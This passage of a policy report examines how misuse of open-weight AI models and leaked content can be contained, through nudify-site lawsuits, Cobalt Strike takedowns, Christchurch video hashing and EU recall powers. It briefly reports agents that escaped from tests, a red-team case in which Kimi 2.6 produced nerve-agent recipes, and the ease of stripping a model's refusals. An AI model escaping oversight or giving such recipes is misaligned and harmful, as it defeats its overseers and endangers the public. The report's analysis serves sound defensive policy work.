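The city did not say in its June 2025 announcement how many sites had reopened under other names. It said it had found more websites run by the defendants, which is partly why the number of sites in the suit rose to 22. Traffic to the ten leading sites that Indicator tracked rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025, around the time of these closures. This small rise doesn't prove that customers moved to the surviving sites, but it also gives no sign that the closures shrank the market.

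The ban on running similar sites is probably more valuable than Briver's $100,000 penalty, because opening a new site under another name would violate the ban. But an owner abroad can more easily ignore a California judgment. None of the 14 companies ISD identified was registered solely in one jurisdiction with transparent ownership. One popular service was registered in England and Belize, and its terms of service specified Estonian law. Even if the owner ignores it, a judgment may persuade an American registrar to cancel the site's address.

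### Meta sues an advertiser

In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, accusing the Hong Kong company of advertising the CrushAI nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram (Claims Journal, 2025). Meta wanted to stop the advertisements, which had kept appearing after it removed earlier ones, according to Indicator. At least 170 business accounts were used to evade Meta's checks, according to its complaint as summarized by the aggregator Particle.news in *Meta Sues Joy Timeline HK for Running 87,000 ‘Nudify’ App Ads*.

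Even if Meta wins the case, CrushAI could keep operating and advertise elsewhere. Some of its advertising might also continue on Meta's platforms, because Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) linked more companies to the apps, and an order against Joy Timeline might not bind them. Other services also continued to advertise. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram after 10 September 2025, three months after Meta sued.

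Links from Facebook and Instagram accounted for about 0.5% of visits to the ten most popular sites ISD studied, compared with 25% from unpaid search results. Meta's influence is probably greater than that, because someone who first sees a service in an advertisement may later type its address directly, and direct visits made up more than half of the total. Still, search engines seem better placed to keep new customers away. ISD found nudify services on the first page of results from Google, Bing and Yahoo.

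Meta brought this case as an advertising platform, so it had records that it would lack as a developer of open-weight models. Meta also said it would share information with other technology companies about the advertisers it removed, which could make it harder for those advertisers to start again on another platform.

### Removing apps and refusing payments

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that could digitally undress women. According to ISD, people had downloaded them more than 705 million times and the apps had earned $117 million. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) reports fewer downloads (483 million) but more revenue ($122 million) as of April. Total downloads can't fall, so the two counts must cover different apps. The apps earned about 17 to 25 cents per download, so most people who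 installed one probably paid nothing.

Both stores removed most of the apps after the January report, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reported in April that users could still find others by searching for words such as "nudify". By June, ISD found none when it searched for similar terms.

Some developers had marketed their nudify apps as face-swapping apps. In July, Chiu demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 of these. Apple removed three of its eight and told the developers of four others to fix violations, according to MacRumors' *Apple and Google Hit With Demand to Pull AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026). Google removed all five of its apps. But Google said that it had already deleted hundreds of such apps, so it evidently has to keep removing new ones. To catch disguised apps, a store has to test what they do with a photograph, because it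 can't tell from their descriptions.

Removing an app also cuts off payments through the store. Websites have more ways to get around payment firms. ISD found card checkouts that charged customers for cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for card companies to identify the seller. One large site recruited people to collect customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App. Several sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that customers can buy through Apple or Google, so the app stores indirectly helped fund services that their own rules prohibit.

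ISD did not measure how many customers give up when they cannot pay by card. Losing those customers would hurt the service, but someone could still make a humiliating picture with a free trial. Payment firms can prevent that only if the service loses enough revenue to close or stop offering free images.

### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025. Since then, it has been a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, certain intimate images without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones (National Law Review, *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect*, 2026). Since 19 May 2026, platforms covered by the Act have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

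The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the platform rules. It warned 12 nudify companies that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. They could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The 12 companies are few compared with the 181 sites in ISD's sample. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, published in September 2026, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that ignored their requests. It had apparently not announced a first case by late November.

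It is unclear how well the Act fits these services. It covers platforms that mainly host users' content, and sites that regularly publish or make available intimate images without consent, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. A service that gives an image to one customer and then deletes it could argue that it has nothing to remove. Victims also need to know where to send a request, and Chiu told Mantzarlis that it is almost impossible to tell which site made an image. The Act is probably more useful against social networks, where victims can see the picture and report it.

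In April 2026 Britain passed an act that makes it a crime to provide nudify tools, too recently for ISD to judge its effect. Minnesota also banned nudification technology, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July to block the law. Masnick (2026), a technology commentator, condemns nudify apps but considers the Minnesota law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. How such laws define a nudify tool matters to open-weight developers, because a loose definition might cover a general image model that somebody else could adapt.

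### What the model's developer can contribute

If a court obtains the files on an operator's server, the developer can help identify which model the service uses. If two sites use the same unusual derivative, they might share an operator, though both could have downloaded it from the same hub.

If the developer tests a service itself, it should first take legal advice, then use a photograph of an adult who has agreed to the test. Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent has been an offence in Britain since February 2026.

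The developer can also explain to a court how someone altered the model. If an operator claims to run an ordinary photo editor that a few customers abuse, evidence that it trained the model specifically to produce nude bodies would make that claim much less believable. However, the evidence might embarrass a developer that released the model with weak safeguards, which gives the developer a reason to avoid drawing attention to it. San Francisco noted in its complaint, quoted by KQED, that earlier releases of open models "continue to circulate online" after their creators add safeguards to new ones.

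Developers can probably do the most by reporting these services to the companies that supply them. California law penalises companies that knowingly help create fake nude images, according to The Indian Express' *AI ‘nudify’ apps spark legal action against Apple, Google in US*. Chiu's letters stressed that Apple and Google had known about the apps for nearly a year. A documented report from a developer would likewise make it harder for a supplier to claim it didn't know. The developer should list all of the operator's known sites in the report and send it to the registrar, hosting company, search engines and payment firms at the same time.

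Suppose, using invented figures, that commercial services make 70% of all fake nude images. A court closes the sites responsible for half of those images, but 80% of their customers find another service. The closures avert 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 7%, of the harm. If suppliers also cut off the operators' spare sites and search engines hid the alternatives, perhaps only half of the customers would find another service. The same closures would then avert 17.5% of the harm.

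### People who run the model at home

None of the measures against commercial services stops someone who makes these images on a home computer, because that person doesn't need customers, advertising or a payment account. ISD found guides on 4chan, an anonymous forum, that explain how to download the software and generate images locally. The Take It Down Act applies to people who do this only if they publish an image or threaten to.

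Home users also make fake nude images for other people, giving them an alternative to the paid sites. On one 4chan board, 43% of the posts ISD collected were requests for such images. Other users responded to such requests, often for admiration rather than money. A pupil who loses access to a website could therefore get an image without learning to run a model. But the pupil would have to post a classmate's photograph on a public forum and wait for a stranger to respond, and some pupils who would use an instant, private service may not do that.

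Many home users still depend on model hubs. Researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable models, mostly hosted on public sites, that are tuned to depict particular real people. Removing these models would make home use harder for newcomers, who would have to collect photographs of the person and train a model themselves.

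## Containing software and content already released: Cobalt Strike and the Christchurch video

Long before anyone published a model's weights, companies and police were trying to contain files that their owners no longer controlled. Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, a tool for testing network security, are probably the closest precedent. Fortra, which owns the tool, could not recall the copies, but a campaign against them had some success. The cases of a video of the 2019 Christchurch attack and a leaked key for decrypting films help to explain why.

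### How criminals came to use a security tool

Companies hire testers to break into their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. Cobalt Strike helps the tester after getting in. The tester persuades an employee to open a file, which installs a small program called Beacon. Beacon contacts a server the tester controls, and the tester uses the connection to explore the computer, copy data and install other programs.

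Criminals use it in the same way. Fortra vets its customers, but people have cracked older versions so that they run without a valid licence. Britain's National Crime Agency says that criminals have downloaded pirated copies from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s, and that the free training guides made for lawful customers let them use the software with little skill or money. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Some of these attacks delayed chemotherapy. Microsoft also says that hackers used cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices over two years.

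Fortra was therefore in much the same position as an open-weight developer. It added better controls to the next version and asked file-sharing sites to delete cracked copies, but neither step affected copies already on criminals' computers. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) adds that Cobalt Strike's source code had leaked long before.

### The 2023 court order

On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a non-profit through which health organisations share information about threats, to act against the servers that controlled infected computers. The three did not know who was running the servers, but the order let them act against internet addresses without identifying the operators.

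Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC explained in Pallardy's *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals* that Microsoft could take over the IP addresses and domain names that the servers used. Internet providers and national emergency response teams helped take the servers offline. Beacon remained on infected computers but could no longer reach the criminals. Investigators can also redirect its messages to their own server, a technique called sinkholing, to find out whose computers need cleaning.

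The plaintiffs included copyright claims because the criminals were copying and altering Fortra's and Microsoft's code. Amy Hogan-Burney of Microsoft said in TechTarget's *Microsoft, Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike* (2023) that the plaintiffs would seek a permanent injunction after the temporary order, because they expected the criminals to look for new hosts.

The first results were modest. Microsoft reported that the effort had reduced the number of cracked servers it had identified, roughly 1,000, by 25%, according to Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025). Spamhaus, which tracks the servers criminals use to control infected machines, reported in *Botnet Threat Update Q3–2023* (2023) that the number running Cobalt Strike "barely fluctuated" that quarter. *Botnet Threat Update Q4–2023* described the number as rising.

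### The 2024 police operation

Police in several countries then joined in. The National Crime Agency led the investigation, Operation Morpheus, and Europol coordinated it. Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024) dates the main week of action to 24–28 June. Police seized some servers, and police and security companies asked hosting providers to act on others. The targets were 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week.

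That is a stop rate of 86%, as measured by the people who ran the operation. It covers only addresses they had already found, so it leaves out any servers that criminals set up elsewhere afterwards. Censys, which scans the whole internet, found fewer Cobalt Strike servers at the start of July, but the number partly recovered over the next few months. Censys warns that its scans miss some servers, partly because criminals try to hide them.

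The fall in misuse that Spamhaus recorded is harder to credit to the police. *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024) reports that misuse of Cobalt Strike fell by 41% in the first half of 2024, but the week of action came at the very end of that period, so almost all of the fall must have happened earlier. Takedowns by Microsoft and Fortra may have contributed to it. *Botnet Threat Update Jul*, which covers the six months after the operation, records a 12% rise.

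### What Fortra's 80% could mean

Shortly before April 2025, Fortra claimed in *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. It gave no starting number or method. The claim looks inconsistent with Spamhaus' count, which rose from 3,737 servers in the second half of 2024 to 4,107 in the first half of 2025.

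Both could still be right. ITPro reports that Fortra meant copies observed on a daily basis, whereas Spamhaus counts the servers it identifies over six months. The two measures are related roughly as follows:

servers online at once = new servers per day × average days each one stays online

Suppose criminals set up 20 servers a day and each stays online for 50 days. About 1,000 will be online at any time. If faster takedowns cut the average to 10 days, about 200 will be online, a fall of 80%, even though criminals are still setting up 20 a day.

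Fortra said the average time between finding a server and removing it had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide, but it did not give the earlier average. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* (2025) found that Cobalt Strike servers stayed up for a median of five days and a mean of 11.2 days. These figures are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it.

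If it is correct, the campaign achieved less than an 80% cut in criminal use. Criminals still lose time and money when a server disappears early, especially since they often use one server against several victims. But a group that needs only three days to steal a company's files may not care much if its server disappears on the sixth day.

### Whether criminals changed tools

Fortra's figure also leaves out criminals who switched to another tool, most likely Sliver or Havoc, which are also made for security testers. The table uses the server counts in Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2025), *Botnet Threat Update Jul* and *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026).

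| Period | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | Havoc | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 192 | 4,424 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 458 | 5,742 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 515 | 5,870 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 357 | 4,475 |

The estimate of how far Sliver and Havoc replaced Cobalt Strike depends heavily on the starting date. Between the first and last rows, Cobalt Strike lost 2,627 servers while the other two tools together gained 2,678, which would mean full replacement. But most of Cobalt Strike's loss came in the last six months, when it lost 2,341 servers and the other two gained only 946, about 40% as many. Sliver might have become more popular even without the campaign, and Spamhaus does not say whether takedowns or changing preferences caused Cobalt Strike's decline.

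Bridewell's *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also found Sliver rising and Cobalt Strike falling in 2024, but in Recorded Future's ranking Sliver lost fifth place to another tool, RedGuard. Recorded Future found that Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of the attack-tool servers it detected in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. However, Recorded Future had started tracking more tools, which by itself lowers Cobalt Strike's share, and its counts include lawful testers. One network can also distort the totals. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* traced a brief jump in December 2025 to a few blocks of addresses that had recently changed hands, so part of the fall in early 2026 may be the end of that jump.

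The possible move to Sliver matters for open-weight developers because Sliver is open source. Police can take down a Sliver server as easily as a Cobalt Strike one, but Sliver's makers can't argue, as Fortra does, that the copy itself is illegal, because they have given everyone permission to copy it.

### Why the servers were vulnerable

A criminal can keep Cobalt Strike on a private disk without anyone noticing. But to use it against a company, the criminal needs a server that the victim's computers can reach over the internet, and researchers can often find that server by scanning for computers that respond the way Cobalt Strike does. They can also examine Beacon files, which carry identifying marks that help link one server to another.

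Once researchers have found a server, somebody can usually turn it off. Most hosting providers don't want to protect criminal customers, and the 690 instances in Operation Morpheus were spread over only 129 providers. This approach is weaker against providers that do protect such customers. Stark Industries, which Spamhaus describes as a "bulletproof" host, meaning one that shelters criminal customers, ranked second in early 2026 for new control servers of all kinds, with 931.

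Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer does not need a public server, so this approach would miss them. It works better against someone who offers the model to others online, such as the operator of a nudify site. It also works against network intruders who use AI. An attacker may use GLM-5.3 on a private machine to break into a hospital's network, but will usually need a server to control the hospital's computers afterwards, and police can take down that server without knowing which model the attacker used.

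### Matching copies of the Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, and about 4,000 saw it before Facebook removed it, according to Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting*. A user first reported the video 12 minutes after the 17-minute broadcast ended. Before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

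Facebook could delete the original immediately, but then had to recognise the copies. Platforms do this with perceptual hashes, the fingerprints that let investigators find altered copies of known abuse images. In a simple version, software shrinks a frame to a grid of 8 by 8 squares and removes the colour. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the others, producing a 64-digit fingerprint. Compressing the video barely changes which squares are brighter than average, so a compressed copy's fingerprint may differ from the original's in only a few digits. The platform treats two frames as a match if their fingerprints differ in fewer digits than a chosen limit. For a video, it repeats the comparison on frames taken at regular intervals.

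A higher limit catches more of the heavily edited copies but also flags more innocent videos. If the fingerprints of unrelated frames were random, two would differ in 10 or fewer digits about once in 100 million comparisons, and in 20 or fewer about once in 540. Actual fingerprints are not random, since many frames share features such as a bright sky, and platforms use more elaborate fingerprints. But every platform faces the same trade-off, and a large one makes so many comparisons that even a low error rate produces many false matches.

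Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) reports that the company removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of those (about 80%) at upload, before anyone could see them. The remaining 300,000 or so appeared on the site before Facebook removed them. These are Facebook's own figures and leave out any copies it failed to find, so the true share it blocked was lower.

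Some of the copies that escaped detection were recordings of a screen playing the video. A screen recording can add a border, tilt the picture or crop it, which moves the bright and dark areas to different squares. Facebook started matching the soundtrack too, because filming a screen changes the picture much more than the sound. It also shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies through a joint database. Each new version needed its own fingerprint, but the companies could then block further copies of it automatically.

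Facebook never blocked every copy. It later raised its total to 4.5 million removed items, and the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reported that copies were still on the site a year after the attack. Still, the effort probably prevented a lot of harm, because the video does harm when people see it. Stopping 1.2 million uploads spared many people from coming across it, though anyone determined to watch it could find it elsewhere.

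A harmful model does not have to spread as widely as a video to do damage. Even if a hub blocked 80% of attempts to upload a harmful derivative, a capable criminal who obtained one copy could use it as often as they liked.

Matching can still help hubs keep out copies of the model itself, but an exact hash fails if someone alters one weight or converts the file to another format. Techniques for tracing a derivative to its base model are closer to what Facebook used. However, most derivatives of Stable Diffusion or Llama are lawful, whereas a screen recording of the attack is as objectionable as the original. A hub would have to recognise the particular harmful derivative and its descendants without blocking thousands of harmless models built on the same base.

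### A secret short enough to print on a shirt

In early 2007, hackers found a key that unlocked AACS, the copy protection on HD DVD and Blu-ray films. The key was a 16-byte number that can be written as 32 characters. It appeared on a specialist forum in February and had attracted little attention by the time the group that licensed AACS began sending websites legal demands to remove it.

One recipient was Digg, a site where users voted on links. Digg deleted posts containing the key and closed some accounts. On 1 May its users responded by filling the front page with the key, and by that night the founder, Kevin Rose, had announced that Digg would stop deleting it. People put the number on T-shirts, sang it in a video and encoded it in the colours of a flag. They objected to the idea that a company could ban a number, and most of them probably had no plans to copy a film.

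The licensing group changed the keys on new discs within weeks, which was a better option than making threats. The old key still unlocked discs that people had already bought, though, and hackers soon published another key that worked on newer ones. An open-weight developer can't disable downloaded weights this way, but defenders can do something similar by patching the software that a model has learned to attack.

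### Comparing them with model weights

The cases differ in how large the file is, whether outsiders can see someone using it, how easily people can alter it to avoid recognition, and how many companies stand between the file and its users. For a model, it makes sense to consider the stored weights separately from the running model. The file sizes below assume two bytes per weight, a common format. The models range from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with about a billion weights, to GLM-5.3, with 753 billion.

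| | Size | Visibility in use | Ease of alteration | Gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | Quick to download | High, through its servers | Moderate: criminals can disguise a server | Hosting providers and domain registrars |
| Christchurch video | 17 minutes of video | High on public platforms, low in private | Very easy | A few large platforms, plus many small sites |
| AACS key | 16 bytes | Very low | Easy to write in another form | Practically none |
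| Weights as a file | About 2 GB to 1.5 TB | High on a hub, low on a private disk | Easy to convert, harder to retrain | A few large hubs, none for private copies |
| Running model | The same, plus a suitable computer | High to a specialist host, very low at home | Easy for anyone who holds the weights | Hosts and cloud companies, none at home |

Model weights are much larger than the AACS key, which people could memorise or print on a shirt. At 100 megabits per second, Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes about three minutes to download and GLM-5.3 about 33 hours. Size slows casual copying of the largest models, but it does not stop a group that wants one. In March 2023, about a week after Meta offered the first Llama to approved researchers, people were already sharing it over BitTorrent, a system for passing large files directly between users. A LoRA add-on is often small enough to email, so a campaign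 against one may go more like the AACS case than the size of the base model suggests.

A model's size matters more when someone wants to run it, because a misuser of GLM-5.3 may have to rent the hardware. The hardware provider may still see less of the model than Censys can see of a Cobalt Strike server. Someone who rents a bare machine can run the model without exposing it to the internet, so a scan from outside will find nothing. The provider could search the machine, but its other customers have good reasons not to want theirs searched.

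Visibility is therefore the main reason not to expect Fortra's results with an open-weight model. The developer's legal position is also weaker than Fortra's. Fortra and Microsoft could tell a hosting provider that a cracked copy was unlawful however the customer used it. Most copies of an open-weight model are lawful, and a misuser's copy can be identical to a hospital's, so the developer or the police would have to show the provider evidence of what that customer had done.

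## Orders from regulators: the European Union's power to recall a model

A hosting company may refuse to act against a customer whose copy of a model looks the same as everyone else's, but a regulator can put pressure on the developer instead. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to use Article 93 of the EU's AI Act to ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. This resembles the power to recall a faulty car, except that the developer of an open-weight model, unlike a car maker, cannot find most of the copies.

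### From a question to a fine

The Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Office usually starts by asking the developer for information, and can evaluate the model if it needs to know more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including source code. The Office can download an open-weight model's weights itself, but it still needs the developer's help to see training records and internal tests.

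The Commission can then make three kinds of request, listed in the European Commission's *Article 93*. It can ask a developer to:

- meet its ordinary legal duties, such as documenting the model;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk";
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A systemic risk is a risk of widespread harm arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law's wording requires the Commission to evaluate a model before asking a developer to reduce such a risk, but not before asking for a recall. The Commission would still be unwise to skip the evaluation, because it can only ask for a recall where this is "necessary and appropriate". Developers can challenge its decisions at the EU's Court of Justice, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms.

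Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This may be the most useful step for an open-weight model, because the two sides can agree on measures that don't depend on recovering copies. For example, the developer could promise to help software makers patch flaws, or to keep its next model's weights private until outsiders have tested it.

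A developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, it is €15 million, or 30% of turnover. The maximum fine is therefore proportionally larger for small developers, those with a turnover below €500 million.

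### The first four months

The Commission had probably not used Article 93 by early December 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December, dates the Office's first formal questions to 24 August and describes them as the start of enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Office had asked the largest companies how they used outside testers and monitored models after release. On 6 November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests.

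*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where needed. This suggests that the Commission had not publicly ordered a recall by then.

The November questions concerned agents that the companies ran themselves, so they are a poor guide to how the Commission would treat a downloaded model. They do show how hard it is to learn about incidents. Virkkunen said the companies had filed reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Sometimes the companies themselves did not know what their agents were doing. A developer of open weights will usually know even less about copies on other people's machines.

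### What "recall" could mean

The Act defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot, and a model is one component of it. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, recalling a system that deployers have already received means taking any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or its deactivation. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop it from reaching the market while it is in the supply chain. The 2026 amendments left both definitions in place, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows. Article 93 applies the same words to models without defining them again.

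None of the three forms of recall suits downloaded weights. A user who returns a file can still keep a copy. The developer can take its own hosted service offline but cannot shut down or disable copies on other people's computers. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) criticises AI policy proposals that assume one company controls a product's distribution and what happens afterwards. The Act's definition of recall fits that kind of product much better than open weights.

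The word "aiming" gives the Commission a way around this problem. If it applied the definition to models, a developer could comply by making a serious effort, even if many copies survived. If the Commission asked Z.AI to recall GLM-5.3, for example, Z.AI could remove the weights from its own pages, shut down its hosted version in Europe, ask other hosts to stop serving the model, and publish file hashes so that companies could find and delete their copies. It could not trace everyone who had already downloaded the weights. No court has decided how much effort would be enough.

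The definition also refers to systems that deployers have, and the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. The operator of a commercial nudify site would be a deployer, but a recall might not be aimed at someone who makes fake nude images at home for their own use.

Article 93 alone does not appear to let the Commission order a hub such as Hugging Face to delete every mirrored copy of a model. The article covers "providers", meaning those who develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. A hub that stores other people's files does not normally fit that description. The Act's definition of a distributor does not clearly cover a hub either, because it refers to AI systems and not models. The Commission could ask a hub to cooperate, or look for grounds under another law. If the mirrors stayed up, a recall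 could achieve as little as Runway's voluntary withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Acting before the weights are public

The Commission could achieve far more by intervening before a developer publishes the weights. But a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission would not apply the rules to a model still in testing unless it got out and affected the EU market. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers even that situation.

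A staged release may give the Commission a chance to act before anyone can download the weights. Z.AI offered GLM-5.3 through its online service about two weeks before it planned to release the weights. If that service was available in the EU, the model was already on the market there, and the Commission could in principle have asked Z.AI to keep the weights private. But two weeks is a short time to investigate, hold a dialogue and make a defensible request. More than ten weeks passed between the AI Office's first questions in August and its follow-up in November.

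### Which duties still apply to open models

The Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from some duties, including much of the required documentation, unless the models have systemic risk. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Tse and colleagues explain that developers of such models must evaluate and test them, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty is mainly useful before release, because afterwards anyone can download the weights.

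Many of the models in the cases above fall outside these duties. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 took far less computing power than the threshold, yet offenders have used it and its derivatives to make a great deal of abuse material. The Act's strictest rules are designed around what the most advanced models might do, so they will often not cover serious harm from older and smaller ones.

Modified versions of a model can also fall outside the recall power. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so an uploader could make a model much more dangerous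 without clearly becoming responsible for it as a provider.

### What developers must report, and how quickly

The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Indirectly" is broad enough to include harm from a downloaded copy. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers high-risk AI systems but not general-purpose models. The main guide for general-purpose models is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act.

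The Code gives a developer two days to send an initial report if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates and a final report. The Code also encourages developers to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research papers. This is useful for open-weight models, because outsiders are likely to discover misuse first.

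American states have taken a narrower approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", which include catastrophic harm and some cases in which a model escapes its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for reporting.

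| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Catastrophic harm, or certain failures of control or security | Broadly as in California |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
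| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Misuse of a downloaded copy | Probably counts if the harm is serious | Probably counts only if the harm is catastrophic | Probably as in California |

California defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in a specified way, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. California's definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy and modify it, so harm on this scale from a downloaded copy appears to count. A ransomware attack that closed one hospital would usually fall well below the threshold, although it might require a report in Europe. Separate laws determine when CSAM must be reported.

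Short deadlines are of limited help because each one starts only when the developer learns or decides that an incident has occurred. For example, criminals might use a downloaded model to shut down a power grid on 1 March. Police might identify the model on 1 June and tell its developer on 10 June. A report on 12 June would meet the EU's two-day deadline but reach the AI Office more than three months after the attack.

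Most reporting rules also apply only after harm has occurred. When Mindgard got Kimi 2.6 to produce recipes for nerve agents, nobody was hurt, so the finding alone would probably not have been a serious incident under the EU definition. A developer of a model with systemic risk would still have to reassess the risk.

### Developers outside Europe

The AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Foreign developers of models with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, whom the Commission can contact with questions. Collecting a fine is harder. A Chinese company that sells services to European businesses could lose those customers if it ignored the Commission, but a company that only posts free weights on an American hub may have no office, bank account or income in Europe, so it could ignore the Commission with few consequences.

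MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that governments could do much more. He wants the United States to ban models that fail safety assessments and enforce the ban through hubs and cloud companies. He accepts that American law cannot easily reach offshore services, and proposes cooperating with China on narrow risks such as biological weapons. To give China a reason to cooperate, the United States would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling AI in the United States.

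MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only legitimate American users, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. He replies that governments still ban guns and child pornography even though some criminals get them. This comparison supports a ban on possessing a dangerous model better than a recall under Article 93, which does not make it a crime to keep a copy. MacCarthy also says misusers would have to get the weights from a hub or run them on a large company's servers. That is too optimistic, because people can get and run smaller models without either. His plan is more promising for a model the size of GLM-5.3.

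### China's framework

China's government is best placed to influence Z.AI or Moonshot. On 14 September 2026, its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, the third version of its guidance on AI risks. The framework identifies two weaknesses of open models: people can remove, weaken or bypass their safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to check their safeguards.

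The Chinese framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to assess companies against it. According to the same interview, the framework covers security in the open-source ecosystem and sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. Europe's Article 93 deals only with providers, so the Chinese approach covers more of the people involved, at least on paper. Enforcing a rule for users, like enforcing a licence, still requires finding out who broke it.

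Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese measures from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. He also reports that Z.AI has removed its public ledger of software flaws found with GLM-5.3 and now plans to publish findings through state databases. A foreign hospital that runs the affected software may therefore depend on Chinese officials to pass on a warning, or on the software's maintainers to issue a patch.

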